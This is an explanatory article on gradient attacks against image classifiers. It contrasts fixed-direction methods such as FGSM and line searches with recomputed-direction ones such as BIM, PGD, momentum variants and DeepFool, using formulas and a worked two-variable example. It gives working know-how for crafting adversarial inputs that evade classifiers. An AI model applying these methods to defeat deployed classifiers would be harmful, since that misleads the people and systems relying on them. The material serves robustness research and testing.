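# Fix-Directional and Unfix-Directional Gradient Attacks: What Changes When the Perturbation Direction Is Recomputed

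## Gradient attacks and the meaning of a fixed direction

A gradient attack is a method of making a machine-learning classifier err by slightly changing its input in a direction computed from the model's own gradient. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In the most famous one, reprinted in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet had labelled correctly. The picture still looks like a panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. The pattern came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the earliest gradient attacks. Security researchers class such attacks as evasion, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as altering a model's inputs after training.

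In a gradient attack, the attacker chooses which way to push the input and how far. A 2018 paper by Agarwal, Dong, Schonfeld and Hoogs classifies attacks by whether the attacker keeps the direction fixed or recomputes it as the distance changes. Much of the later evidence on how strong attacks are, and on whether they work against other models, bears on this difference, though few of the people who gathered it use the paper's terms.

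### What the attacker computes

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, returns one score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose a picture of a panda scores 9.1 for panda, 7.4 for gibbon and less for every other class. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score, which here is 1.7. An attacker causes an error by bringing the margin below zero.

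Attackers usually use a loss, a single number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The common choice is cross-entropy, which converts the model's scores into probabilities and returns minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. During training, engineers differentiate the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input, which gives the input gradient, written ∇ₓL(x, y) for an input x with true label y. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding component of the input increases.

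Computing the gradient takes a forward pass through the network, from the input to the loss, and then a backward pass from the loss to the input, as *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) describes. An attack with T steps repeats both passes T times. It recomputes the gradient at each step because the gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current input x, and the slope may differ once the attacker has moved the input.

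The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, and its meaning depends on the norm. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) explains that under the L∞ norm, any number of pixels may change, but none by more than ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 components. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, changing every component by 8/255, a common budget in published comparisons, produces a perturbation with an L∞ size of about 0.03 and an L2 length of about 1.74.

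The direction also depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. For a two-component input with gradient (4, −3), an attacker under an L∞ limit keeps only the signs and moves along (1, −1), because each component can change by the full limit regardless of its slope. Under an L2 limit, the attacker divides the gradient by its length and moves along (0.8, −0.6), which changes the component with the steeper slope more. Either direction can serve as the fixed direction of an attack.

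These attacks need access to the gradient, so researchers mostly study them in the white-box setting. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including its training data. It classes an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the data as gray-box, though that attacker can still compute every gradient. Wiyatno and colleagues define white-box as complete access to the target model's architecture and parameters, which is closer to what an attack needs and to how papers on gradient attacks use the term. According to NIST, the main reason to consider such well-informed attackers is that studying them shows how a system performs in the worst case.

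An attacker who can't access the target model's gradients can compute a perturbation on another model, the source, and apply it to the target. If the perturbation causes the target to err too, it has transferred. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) attribute transfer to the similar decision boundaries of models trained on similar data.

Attacks also differ in the error the attacker wants. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label and raises the loss for the true class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t, say "gibbon", and lowers the loss L(x, t). The two kinds of attack generally perturb the same input in different directions. In both, the attacker can compute the direction once or keep recomputing it.

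### The 2018 definition

Agarwal, Dong, Schonfeld and Hoogs write the perturbation as δ = εV, where V is a vector with as many components as the input and ε is a number that sets how far the input moves along V. They call an attack "fix-directional" (fixed-direction) if V stays constant while ε varies, and "unfix-directional" (recomputed-direction) if the direction can change during the attack. They drew the distinction to develop a score for how sensitive a classifier is to fixed-direction noise on a particular input.

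They name two fixed-direction attacks: FGSM, whose V is the sign of the gradient, and the fast gradient method (FGM), which keeps the gradient's proportions. They classify the iterative sign method, also called I-FGSM or the basic iterative method (BIM), as an unfixed-direction attack. It takes many small FGSM-like steps and computes a new gradient before each. They also describe DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack but don't assign them to either class.

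Geometrically, the formula means that a fixed-direction attack can move an input only along a single ray. A CIFAR-10 image can move in 3,072 independent directions, but the attacker chooses one combination of them before testing any perturbation length.

One check for a fixed direction is to double the budget. Under FGSM, this doubles every entry of the perturbation and changes nothing else. For the iterative sign method, *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) sets the step size at ε/N for an attack of N steps, so doubling the budget makes every step twice as long. The attack then passes through different intermediate points, where the gradient may have different signs. The perturbation for 8/255 therefore need not be twice the perturbation for 4/255, and there may be no single V that describes both.

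The direction is fixed only for a given input, so FGSM computes a separate V for every picture. Pixel values also have limits, and clipping to those limits can move the perturbed picture slightly off the ray. If a pixel is at 0.98 and the perturbation would add 0.05, the attacker has to stop at 1, so the pixel changes by only 0.02. This could happen often on images with many very dark or very bright pixels, but it involves no new gradient. An iterative attack that computes a new gradient at each step still counts as recomputing the direction, even if each gradient happens to point the same way as the last and the attack travels in a straight line.

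*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) illustrates the effect of varying ε along one direction by adding the same noise pattern to an image at three strengths. The attack fails at a strength of 0.05, and the loss grows as the noise gets stronger. In this example, the direction was good enough and only the size of the step mattered. Increasing ε is not always enough, however. *Random Directional Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports an image that was seriously deformed at ε = 0.3, yet the classifier still gave the correct class with more than 90% confidence. The paper concludes that an effective direction may lie far from the gradient, and proposes a hill-climbing search to find one. Its single example shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does.

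More recent work also separates direction from length, which a simple count of an attack's steps does not do, but it fixes the length and varies the direction, the reverse of the 2018 definition. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) starts from the direction v that an attack has found and samples other directions around it. A parameter κ controls how tightly the samples cluster around v, from nearly uniform noise at low κ to nearly v itself at high κ. If the model errs even at low κ, ordinary noise of the same size could plausibly cause the error as well. If it errs only at high κ, the attack has found a narrow corner case.

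### One step and one direction

The 2018 terms "fix-directional" and "unfix-directional" are rare. The usual terms are "single-step" and "iterative", and the same distinction was made before 2018 under slightly different names. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), an early survey, uses "one-time" for single-step attacks. Another survey with the same main title, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), uses "single-shot", and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) uses "one-shot". The wording has since settled somewhat. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both describe FGSM as a single-step attack and contrast it with iterative attacks.

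Single-step versus iterative is a different distinction from fixed versus recomputed direction, although the two coincide in the standard examples. FGSM is single-step and has a fixed direction, while BIM is iterative and recomputes its direction. "Single-step" and "iterative" describe how often the attacker updates the adversarial example, and an attacker can do a lot of repeated work without changing the direction.

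A line search is the clearest case. The attacker computes the direction V once and then looks for the shortest length along it that causes an error. Suppose the attacker starts at ε = 1/255 and doubles ε after each failure. The model classifies the picture correctly at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, and errs at 8/255. The attacker then searches between 4/255 and 8/255, failing at 6/255 and succeeding at 7/255, which is the answer to the nearest 1/255. The search could be called iterative because it took six trials, but it used only one gradient, and every picture tested lies on the same ray.

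(Halving the interval in this way assumes that an input which is misclassified at one length stays misclassified at every greater length. Nothing guarantees that for a neural network. The model may err at 3/255, recover at 4/255 and err again at 8/255, in which case the search above reports 7/255 or so and misses the shorter error.)

| Procedure | Input gradients | Budgets tried | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
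| FGSM at 8/255 | 1 | 1 | Fixed |
| Line search along FGSM's direction, as above | 1 | 6 | Fixed |
| Ten-step iterative sign method at 8/255 | 10 | 1 | Recomputed |
| The same ten-step method, run again at six budgets | 60 | 6 | Recomputed |

The way software runs an attack can also make a fixed direction look recomputed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares 102 implementations of gradient attacks. For attacks like FGSM that take a budget ε as given, it searches for the smallest budget that works by rerunning the whole attack at each one, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success, then narrowing the interval between the two. In its L∞ results on CIFAR-10, FGSM uses 40 forward and 20 backward passes, like an iterative attack of moderate length. But each run starts from the same unperturbed image, so for a model without random components, every backward pass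 computes the same gradient. An attacker who stored V after the first run would need no more backward passes.

Some descriptions of the usual pair come close to the idea of direction. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* says that several steps allow an attacker to "explore better direction" but require more queries to the model and more computation. A line search also needs extra queries, but it doesn't explore directions, so it should lack any advantage that comes from doing so, however many trials the attacker allows. The 2018 division is useful in practice because it separates the benefit of a better-chosen length from that of a better-chosen direction, while "iterative" can cover both.

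Some papers that classify attacks by step count also use other classes. *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients* (2020) lists single-step and multi-step attacks, then adds optimization-based attacks, such as Carlini-Wagner, and gradient-free attacks. Gradient-free attacks need only the model's confidence values and search for a perturbation by estimating the gradient or using an evolutionary algorithm. They can change direction as often as the attacker likes without computing a gradient, so they fall outside the 2018 division of gradient attacks.

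### Budget, scope and components

The most common of the other classifications is by the attacker's goal. Cinà and colleagues distinguish fixed-budget attacks from minimum-norm attacks. In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker sets a limit ε and looks for the worst error subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. In a minimum-norm attack, the attacker looks for the smallest ‖δ‖ that changes the prediction. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) makes much the same distinction between "constraint" and "optimized" perturbations.

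A fixed budget and a fixed direction are independent properties of an attack. *AttackBench* classifies both FGSM and BIM as fixed-budget attacks, but only FGSM keeps its direction. A line search along FGSM's direction also keeps the direction fixed, but its goal is a minimum-norm perturbation. It can at best find the smallest adversarial perturbation along that direction, and a shorter one may exist in another. *AttackBench* classifies DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner as minimum-norm attacks, which describes their goal but not whether their direction stays constant.

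Applying the same perturbation to every input is also different from using a fixed direction, although the two are similar. Most attacks compute a separate perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is a single vector v that an attacker adds to every input, chosen so that f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most inputs x, where f(x) is the predicted label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* notes that finding v may take a number of training samples, but the attack then doesn't depend on any particular input. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* adds that such attacks are easier to carry out in the real world because the attacker prepares the perturbation only once.

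So a universal perturbation stays constant while the input changes, whereas the V of the 2018 definition stays constant while the length changes. FGSM has a fixed direction and is not universal. An attacker might, conversely, compute a universal perturbation through thousands of gradient steps over many training pictures, and the vector that comes out would be the same for every picture although its direction shifted all through the calculation. (Readers of older surveys should also know that the 2018 *Adversarial Examples* calls an attack universal if it works against all models, which is closer to what others call transfer.)

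Sheatsley and colleagues give the most detailed scheme, which breaks attacks into components instead of sorting them into classes. The components that turn a point in the input space into gradient-like information form what they call the "surface". These are the derivatives of the class scores, a loss function, an optional saliency map that weights the input components, and a norm. The components that move the point form the "traveler". These are an optional random start, an optional change of variables that keeps pixel values within their limits, and an optimizer. They considered four losses, three saliency maps (one of which leaves the gradient unchanged), three norms and four optimizers, with the random start and the change of variables each switched on or off. These choices combine into 576 attacks, of which 568 were new and eight were already known, including BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

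The scheme's 576 combinations of loss, norm and optimizer do not specify whether the direction is fixed or recomputed. FGSM is not among the eight known attacks, but in the scheme's terms it would have the same surface as BIM, with cross-entropy loss, no saliency map and the L∞ norm. At the unperturbed image, both attacks use the same gradient signs, so their first steps differ only in length. FGSM evaluates the surface only once, while BIM evaluates it again before each new step, at the point the previous step reached. An experiment that compares attacks differing in several components at once cannot show how much of the result comes from recomputing the direction. Comparing FGSM with BIM under the same loss and budget isolates that effect much better.

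## FGSM and its iterative versions, step by step

FGSM and its iterative versions use the same loss and, usually, an L∞ budget. They differ in where the attacker computes the gradient and how the attacker turns it into a step. In their formulas, x is the original input, y is its true label, L is the loss, and ε sets the size of the perturbation δ.

### One gradient: FGM, FGSM and the line search

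The fast gradient method (FGM) moves the input along the gradient itself. Agarwal, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the fixed-direction class, write it as

δ = ε · ∇ₓL(x, y)

In this form the length of the perturbation depends on the length of the gradient as well as on ε, so ε alone does not limit it. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradient's length is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. If the margin is equally steep at both inputs, one correctly classified with 60% confidence has a gradient forty times as long as one correctly classified with 99% confidence, and the same ε perturbs it forty times as far.

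Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, avoid this by dividing the gradient by its L2 length:

δ = ε · ∇ₓL(x, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂

The perturbation now has an L2 length of exactly ε. Both formulas perturb the input in the same direction, but the length of the perturbation in "FGM at ε = 0.1" can differ greatly depending on which formula a paper uses.

The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each entry:

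δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, so every component with a nonzero slope changes by exactly ε, however small the slope. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the rule by replacing the loss with its linear approximation at x. The rule gives the best possible step for that approximation under an L∞ budget. For the panda picture they used an ε of 0.007, which matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after conversion to GoogLeNet's number range.

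Agarwal and colleagues consider the plain gradient the most effective direction in theory, and argue that taking its sign weakens the attack. To first order, they are right when perturbations have equal L2 length, but the sign is more effective when perturbations have equal L∞ size.

In the targeted version of either method, the attacker uses the gradient of L(x, t) and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

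Neither formula specifies ε, but a line search can find it. The original versions of FGM and FGSM in *Foolbox*, a Python package of attacks (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), both worked this way. They computed the gradient once, at the original input, then looked for the smallest ε that made the model err. FGM searched along the gradient, and FGSM along its signs. According to an older Foolbox documentation page, *Gradient-based attacks*, the software by default raises the step size until the model misclassifies the input, trying up to 1,000 sizes with a maximum of 1.

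This scan is slower than the doubling and halving described earlier, but it finds the first error along the ray unless that error falls between two trial lengths. It may take 1,000 forward passes, but it still requires only one gradient computation.

The current version of Foolbox lists a random start as the only option for FGM and FGSM, with no search over step sizes. Two results labeled "Foolbox FGSM" may therefore measure different things, one the smallest step size that succeeds on each picture and the other the success rate at a step size chosen beforehand.

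### A small example

The following margin is an illustration chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not a trained model. It has two input components:

m(x) = 1 − x₁ + 0.5·x₂ − 2·max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.25)

The last term is zero until 2x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.25 and then grows in proportion to the excess. The margin therefore has two flat pieces and bends where they meet, along the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 0.25. Many neural networks consist of very many such pieces. The input starts at (0, 0), where the margin is 1, and the attacker wants to make the margin negative.

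The loss here is −m. Two-class cross-entropy would give the same signs and the same ray, because its gradient is a positive multiple of −m's. Before the bend, the gradient of the loss is (1, −0.5), so lowering x₂ helps the attacker. Beyond the bend it is (5, 1.5), so both slopes are steeper and the attacker gains by raising x₂ instead.

With a budget of 0.4, FGSM computes the gradient at the origin, takes its signs (1, −1) and moves to (0.4, −0.4). There 2x₁ + x₂ is 0.4, which is 0.15 past the bend. The margin is 1 − 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.10, so the model is still right and the attack fails.

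The true margin fell below the 0.4 that the linear approximation had predicted. FGSM still failed because it used the whole budget for x₂ in a direction that stopped reducing the margin partway through the step.

A line search would succeed with a slightly larger perturbation. On the ray (t, −t), the margin beyond the bend is 1.5 − 3.5t, which reaches zero at t = 3/7, or about 0.429. With 1,000 evenly spaced trials up to 1, the search would first succeed on the 429th.

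FGM, which follows the gradient itself and is scaled here to fill the L∞ budget, succeeds where FGSM fails. It moves along the ray (t, −t/2), where the margin beyond the bend is 1.5 − 4.25t and reaches zero at an L∞ size of about 0.353. At the full budget of 0.4, FGM reaches (0.4, −0.2), where the margin is −0.20. The signs are the better choice under this norm for a linear loss, but FGM does better here because it moves x₂ less in what turned out to be the wrong direction.

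### Recomputing: the basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced the basic iterative method (BIM, or I-FGSM) as a direct extension of FGSM, with this update:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the input after t steps and α is the step size. The only change to the gradient is that the attacker computes it at xₜ instead of x. Clip keeps every component within ε of its original value and within the valid pixel range. With ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that starts at 250 between 242 and 255.

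Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. That gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 steps at ε = 16. They chose this rule of thumb so that the attack could reach the edge of the allowed region with a manageable amount of computation.

Dong and colleagues mention the simpler option described earlier, which is to set the step size to α = ε/T for an attack of T steps. The steps then can't add up to more than ε, so the attacker doesn't need clipping to stay within the budget.

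The step size affects how much the attacker gains from recomputing the gradient. With α = ε/T, a component of the perturbation reaches the edge of its range only if its gradient sign is the same at every step. With 10 steps of 1 and a budget of 8, a component can take one wrong step and still reach the edge, but not two. If the total step length barely exceeds the budget, recomputing the gradient can reveal a wrong direction when too few steps remain to correct it.

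In the example, four steps of 0.1 with a budget of 0.4 go as follows:

| Step | Gradient computed at | Signs | New point | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.85 |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.1) | (1, −1) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.70 |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.2) | (1, −1) | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.45 |
| 4 | (0.3, −0.3) | (1, 1) | (0.4, −0.2) | −0.20 |

The first three steps move in the same direction as FGSM. The third crosses the bend, so the fourth moves x₂ in the opposite direction, and the attack succeeds within the budget at which FGSM failed. Six more steps of 0.1, with clipping, would bring the attack to (0.4, 0.4), where the margin is −1.1, the lowest in the allowed square.

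The successful point (0.4, −0.2) happens to lie on the ray that FGM follows. Every perturbation lies on some ray from the original input, so a fixed-direction attack can reach any point if the attacker picks the right direction in advance. Recomputing the gradient helps the attacker find a good direction when the gradient at the original input doesn't give one.

Some iterative attacks take steps proportional to the gradient, but sign steps are common under an L∞ budget. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) explains that a sign step always goes to the edge of a small region around the current point, so the attack makes rapid progress even where the gradient is tiny. A step proportional to the gradient would barely move the input there.

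### PGD: projection and a random start

In the literature on attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) usually means the basic iterative method from a random starting point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it a standard test of robustness. Its rule is

x₀ = x + u

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where u is a random perturbation within the budget and Π is projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. Under an L∞ budget, projection clips each component separately, exactly as BIM does. Under an L2 budget it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε and keeps its proportions.

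The name "projected gradient descent" (PGD) causes some confusion. Kurakin and colleagues point out in their competition report that it was already the name of a general optimisation method, and that BIM projects in the same way, so only the random start distinguishes PGD from BIM. The older Foolbox documentation used the name PGD for an attack that started at the original input by default, and described this attack as also known as BIM. Its default settings were 40 steps of 0.01, while the attack listed as BIM used 10 steps of 0.05. In the current Foolbox, PGD has a random start by default and BIM does not.

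Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with pixel values from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 out of 255 and steps of 2, with 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. The steps add up to 0.4 on MNIST and to 14 or 40 on CIFAR-10, more than the budget in each case, so the perturbation can change direction along the way. A component that starts at −8 needs eight steps of 2 to reach +8, which is possible with 20 steps but not with 7.

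One reason to start somewhere other than the original input is that the iterative attack can get stuck, as it does in the example if the budget falls to 0.25. From the origin with steps of 0.1, the attack goes to (0.1, −0.1), then (0.2, −0.2), and clipping stops the third step at (0.25, −0.25). This point lies exactly on the bend, where 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.25 = 0 and max(0, z) has no unique derivative. If the attacker takes the derivative there as 0, the gradient signs are again (1, −1), and clipping prevents any further movement. The margin stays at 0.625, so the attack fails however many more gradients the attacker computes.

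Yet a perturbation within this budget does work. At (0.1, 0.1), which is already past the bend, the signs are (1, 1). Two steps from there, the second one clipped, lead to (0.25, 0.25), where the margin is 1 − 0.25 + 0.125 − 1 = −0.125, so the attack succeeds. The smallest L∞ budget at which any perturbation works is 3/13, or about 0.231, along the direction (1, 1).

The only difference is which side of the bend the attacker sees. From the origin, every gradient within this budget points towards the corner (0.25, −0.25), so recomputing it gives the same wrong direction.

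With enough sufficiently small steps, the attack succeeds from any start in the square where x₁ + x₂ is positive and fails from any start where it is negative. A uniformly random start therefore succeeds half the time, and the probability that ten independent random starts all fail is about 1 in 1,000.

A random start can also help an attack that computes only one gradient. From (0.1, 0.1), a single sign step of 0.25 followed by clipping also gives (0.25, 0.25). Over all random starts, this one-gradient version succeeds about 22% of the time, compared with 50% for the version with many small steps. The random start and the recomputation both help in this example, so comparing plain FGSM with randomly started PGD would mix their effects.

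(A one-gradient attack with a random start also fits awkwardly into the 2018 definition. The total perturbation is the random offset plus the gradient step, so changing the length of the step does not move the input along a ray from the original picture. The direction of the step itself stays fixed.)

Researchers often repeat PGD from several random starts and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues used up to 20 starts of 100 steps each on MNIST. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) states that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness, because the attacker explores more of the input space. Its attack picks starting points at half the distance of the best perturbation found so far, which keeps later runs closer to the original input.

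The start may matter less on a real network than it does in the example. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart, with angles near 90° between them, but the final losses were closely concentrated with no outliers, so most starts on those networks led to about equally good perturbations. They acknowledge that a much better point could still exist where gradient steps rarely reach it. In the example, with a budget of 0.25, a start on the wrong side never reaches the good corner.

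### Momentum: recomputed, but slow to turn

The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM) computes a new gradient at every step, like I-FGSM, but steps along a running total of the gradients so far. Dong and colleagues define it with two updates:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total g starts at zero, and α is ε/T. The L1 norm in the first line is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so dividing by it gives every new gradient the same total size. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. At μ = 0, only the newest gradient counts and the method is I-FGSM. At μ = 0.5, the newest gradient has weight 1, the one before it 0.5 and the one before that 0.25. At μ = 1, the default in the older Foolbox, all gradients have equal weight.

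Dong and colleagues wanted perturbations that would transfer to other models. They argued that FGSM "underfits" the source model because it assumes a linear loss, while I-FGSM "overfits" because it follows each new gradient greedily and can end in a poor local maximum. Momentum should steady the direction and help the attack get past small bumps in the loss. Wiyatno and colleagues say momentum smooths the path and prevents strong oscillation.

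In the example, adding momentum with a budget of 0.4, four steps and μ = 1 leads to the same point as FGSM. The first three gradients are each (1, −0.5), which normalise to (0.667, −0.333), so their total is (2, −1). The fourth gradient is (5, 1.5), which normalises to (0.769, 0.231). Adding it gives (2.769, −0.769), whose signs are still (1, −1), so the attack ends at (0.4, −0.4) with a margin of 0.10 and fails.

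The attacker computed four gradients at four different points. The fourth gave the right sign for x₂, but the running total still had the wrong one. It would take five gradients like the fourth to outweigh the first three. x₂ would change direction at the fourth step only if μ were below about 0.43.

The normalisation is part of the reason. Without it, the fourth gradient would count for more, because the loss is steeper beyond the bend, and the four gradients would add up to exactly (8, 0). The last step would then leave x₂ at −0.3. The margin at (0.4, −0.3) is −0.05, so the attack would narrowly succeed. Dong and colleagues normalise because they observed that the gradient's size varies between iterations. They add that any norm would work.

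By the 2018 definition, MI-FGSM is a recomputed-direction attack because its direction can change at any step. In practice it lies between the two classes. The larger μ is, the more opposing gradients must accumulate before a component of the direction reverses, and in the example at μ = 1 the path is exactly FGSM's ray. This slows the attack when the gradient changes sign once and keeps the new sign, as it does here. It should help when the signs alternate between steps, because I-FGSM would then waste steps undoing its own moves.

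Later methods modify the momentum rule. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) lists one, NI-FGSM, which uses a standard optimisation technique called Nesterov's accelerated gradient. The attacker computes each gradient slightly ahead, at the point to which momentum alone would carry the input. With the same settings in the example, the attacker gets a gradient from the far side of the bend one step sooner. The total for x₂ after four steps is −0.205 instead of −0.769, which is closer to zero but still negative, and the attack still fails.

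The momentum rule also works under an L2 budget. The attacker divides the running total by its L2 length instead of taking its signs, which gives a momentum version of iterative FGM.

### Counting the gradients

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines one-step methods by the number of gradients they compute. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark of classifier robustness, notes that researchers usually measure the complexity of a white-box attack by how many gradients it computes.

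FGM and FGSM each need one gradient computation, as does a line search of any length along either direction. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM need T, since momentum only reuses earlier gradients. PGD with R random starts requires R × T, or 2,000 for the heaviest MNIST test by Mądry and colleagues. Restarts can run in parallel on suitable hardware, but the steps within a run must be sequential because each gradient depends on where the previous step ended.

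The older Foolbox ran a binary search, with 20 steps by default, to find the smallest ε at which an iterative attack succeeded. It scaled the step size with ε to keep their ratio constant. The search could require up to 200 gradient computations for a 10-step BIM and 800 for a 40-step PGD, although the software could stop a run early once the model misclassified the input.

In the example, the extra gradients buy the following:

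| Method | Gradients | Smallest L∞ budget that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Line search along the signs (FGSM) | 1 | 0.429 |
| MI-FGSM, four steps of ε/4, μ = 1 | 4 for each budget tried | 0.429 |
| Line search along the gradient (FGM) | 1 | 0.353 |
| I-FGSM, four steps of ε/4 | 4 for each budget tried | 0.353 |
| I-FGSM from the origin, many small steps with clipping | 1 per step | just above 0.25 |
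| Best possible perturbation | – | 0.231 |

In this example, four recomputed gradients do no better than one gradient followed by a good line search. Recomputing helps when the attacker takes enough small steps to cross the bend and then reverse fully. Even then, an attack that starts from the origin fails for budgets between 0.231 and 0.25, because it never crosses the bend. Only measurement can show how often real networks behave like this example, though Dong and colleagues found I-FGSM much more effective than FGSM on the models for which they computed the perturbations.

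An attack that searches over lengths isn't necessarily fixed-direction, because it can also recompute the direction. For example, in the source code of SecML, a Python library for testing the security of machine learning, Biggio, Demontis and Melis combine PGD with a line search that repeatedly halves an interval.

Other attacks keep part of the first gradient and recompute the rest. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) builds an importance map from the gradient of the true class's score at the original image. It averages the gradient's absolute values over the colour channels at each position, caps the most extreme ones and rescales the map to a mean of 1. The map guides how much of the perturbation each part of the image receives. It stays the same throughout the attack, but the signs can still change from step to step.

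## DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the unclear cases

The 2018 paper does not classify DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack. Both are minimum-norm attacks with no budget ε to double, so looking at how each algorithm computes its perturbation direction helps classify them.

### DeepFool: the nearest linear boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. It has two classes and an affine margin, meaning a weighted sum of the input components plus a constant:

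m(x) = a · x + b

The boundary between the classes, where m = 0, is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat hyperplane in more. A perturbation r reaches it from x if a · r = −m(x). The product a · r equals ‖a‖₂ times ‖r‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so for a correctly classified input the shortest r points directly against a. Its length is m(x)/‖a‖₂, and the perturbation itself is

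r = −m(x) · a / ‖a‖₂²

With more classes, each wrong class has one such boundary. Let mₖ(x) be the true class's score minus the score of class k. The distance to the boundary with class k is mₖ(x)/‖∇mₖ(x)‖₂, and DeepFool moves toward the nearest boundary.

The class DeepFool aims for need not be the one with the second-highest score. In the panda picture from earlier, panda scores 9.1 and gibbon 7.4. Suppose that lemur scores 6.1. If the panda-gibbon margin has a gradient of length 2, the gibbon boundary is 1.7/2 = 0.85 away. If the panda-lemur margin has a gradient of length 5, the lemur boundary is 3.0/5 = 0.6 away, so DeepFool aims for lemur. Agarwal and colleagues remark that the most efficient direction often leads to a class other than the runner-up.

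A neural network's boundaries are not flat, so DeepFool repeats the calculation:

1. At the current point, compute the class scores and their gradients.
2. Treat every margin mₖ as affine, with the value and slope it has at this point, and find the nearest boundary.
3. Step exactly onto that boundary.
4. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise go back to the first step.

The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps. In practice, the search can end on the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the sum by 1.02. This overshoot is a small fixed-direction move, since it lengthens the perturbation without changing its direction.

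With two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method, which finds where a curve reaches zero by following its tangent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also describe it as gradient descent with an adaptive step size. They call it greedy and don't guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. On their networks, it usually needed fewer than three iterations.

DeepFool can compute many gradients even when it takes few iterations, because each iteration needs the gradient of every class score it compares. For a ten-class model, that means ten gradients per iteration. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the number of classes to test and the maximum number of iterations among DeepFool's settings, and both limit how many gradients the attack computes. The report also states that the attack works only without a target, which follows from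 its always choosing the nearest boundary.

### DeepFool on the example

The margin from the previous section was m(x) = 1 − x₁ + 0.5·x₂ − 2·max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.25), starting at (0, 0). There the margin is 1 and its gradient is (−1, 0.5), whose squared length is 1.25. DeepFool's first step is therefore

r = −1 · (−1, 0.5) / 1.25 = (0.8, −0.4)

with an L2 length of 0.894. The linear approximation predicts a margin of zero at this point. The real margin is −1.9, because the slope gets much steeper beyond the bend. The model has erred, so DeepFool stops after one step in one direction, and the overshoot brings the length to 0.912.

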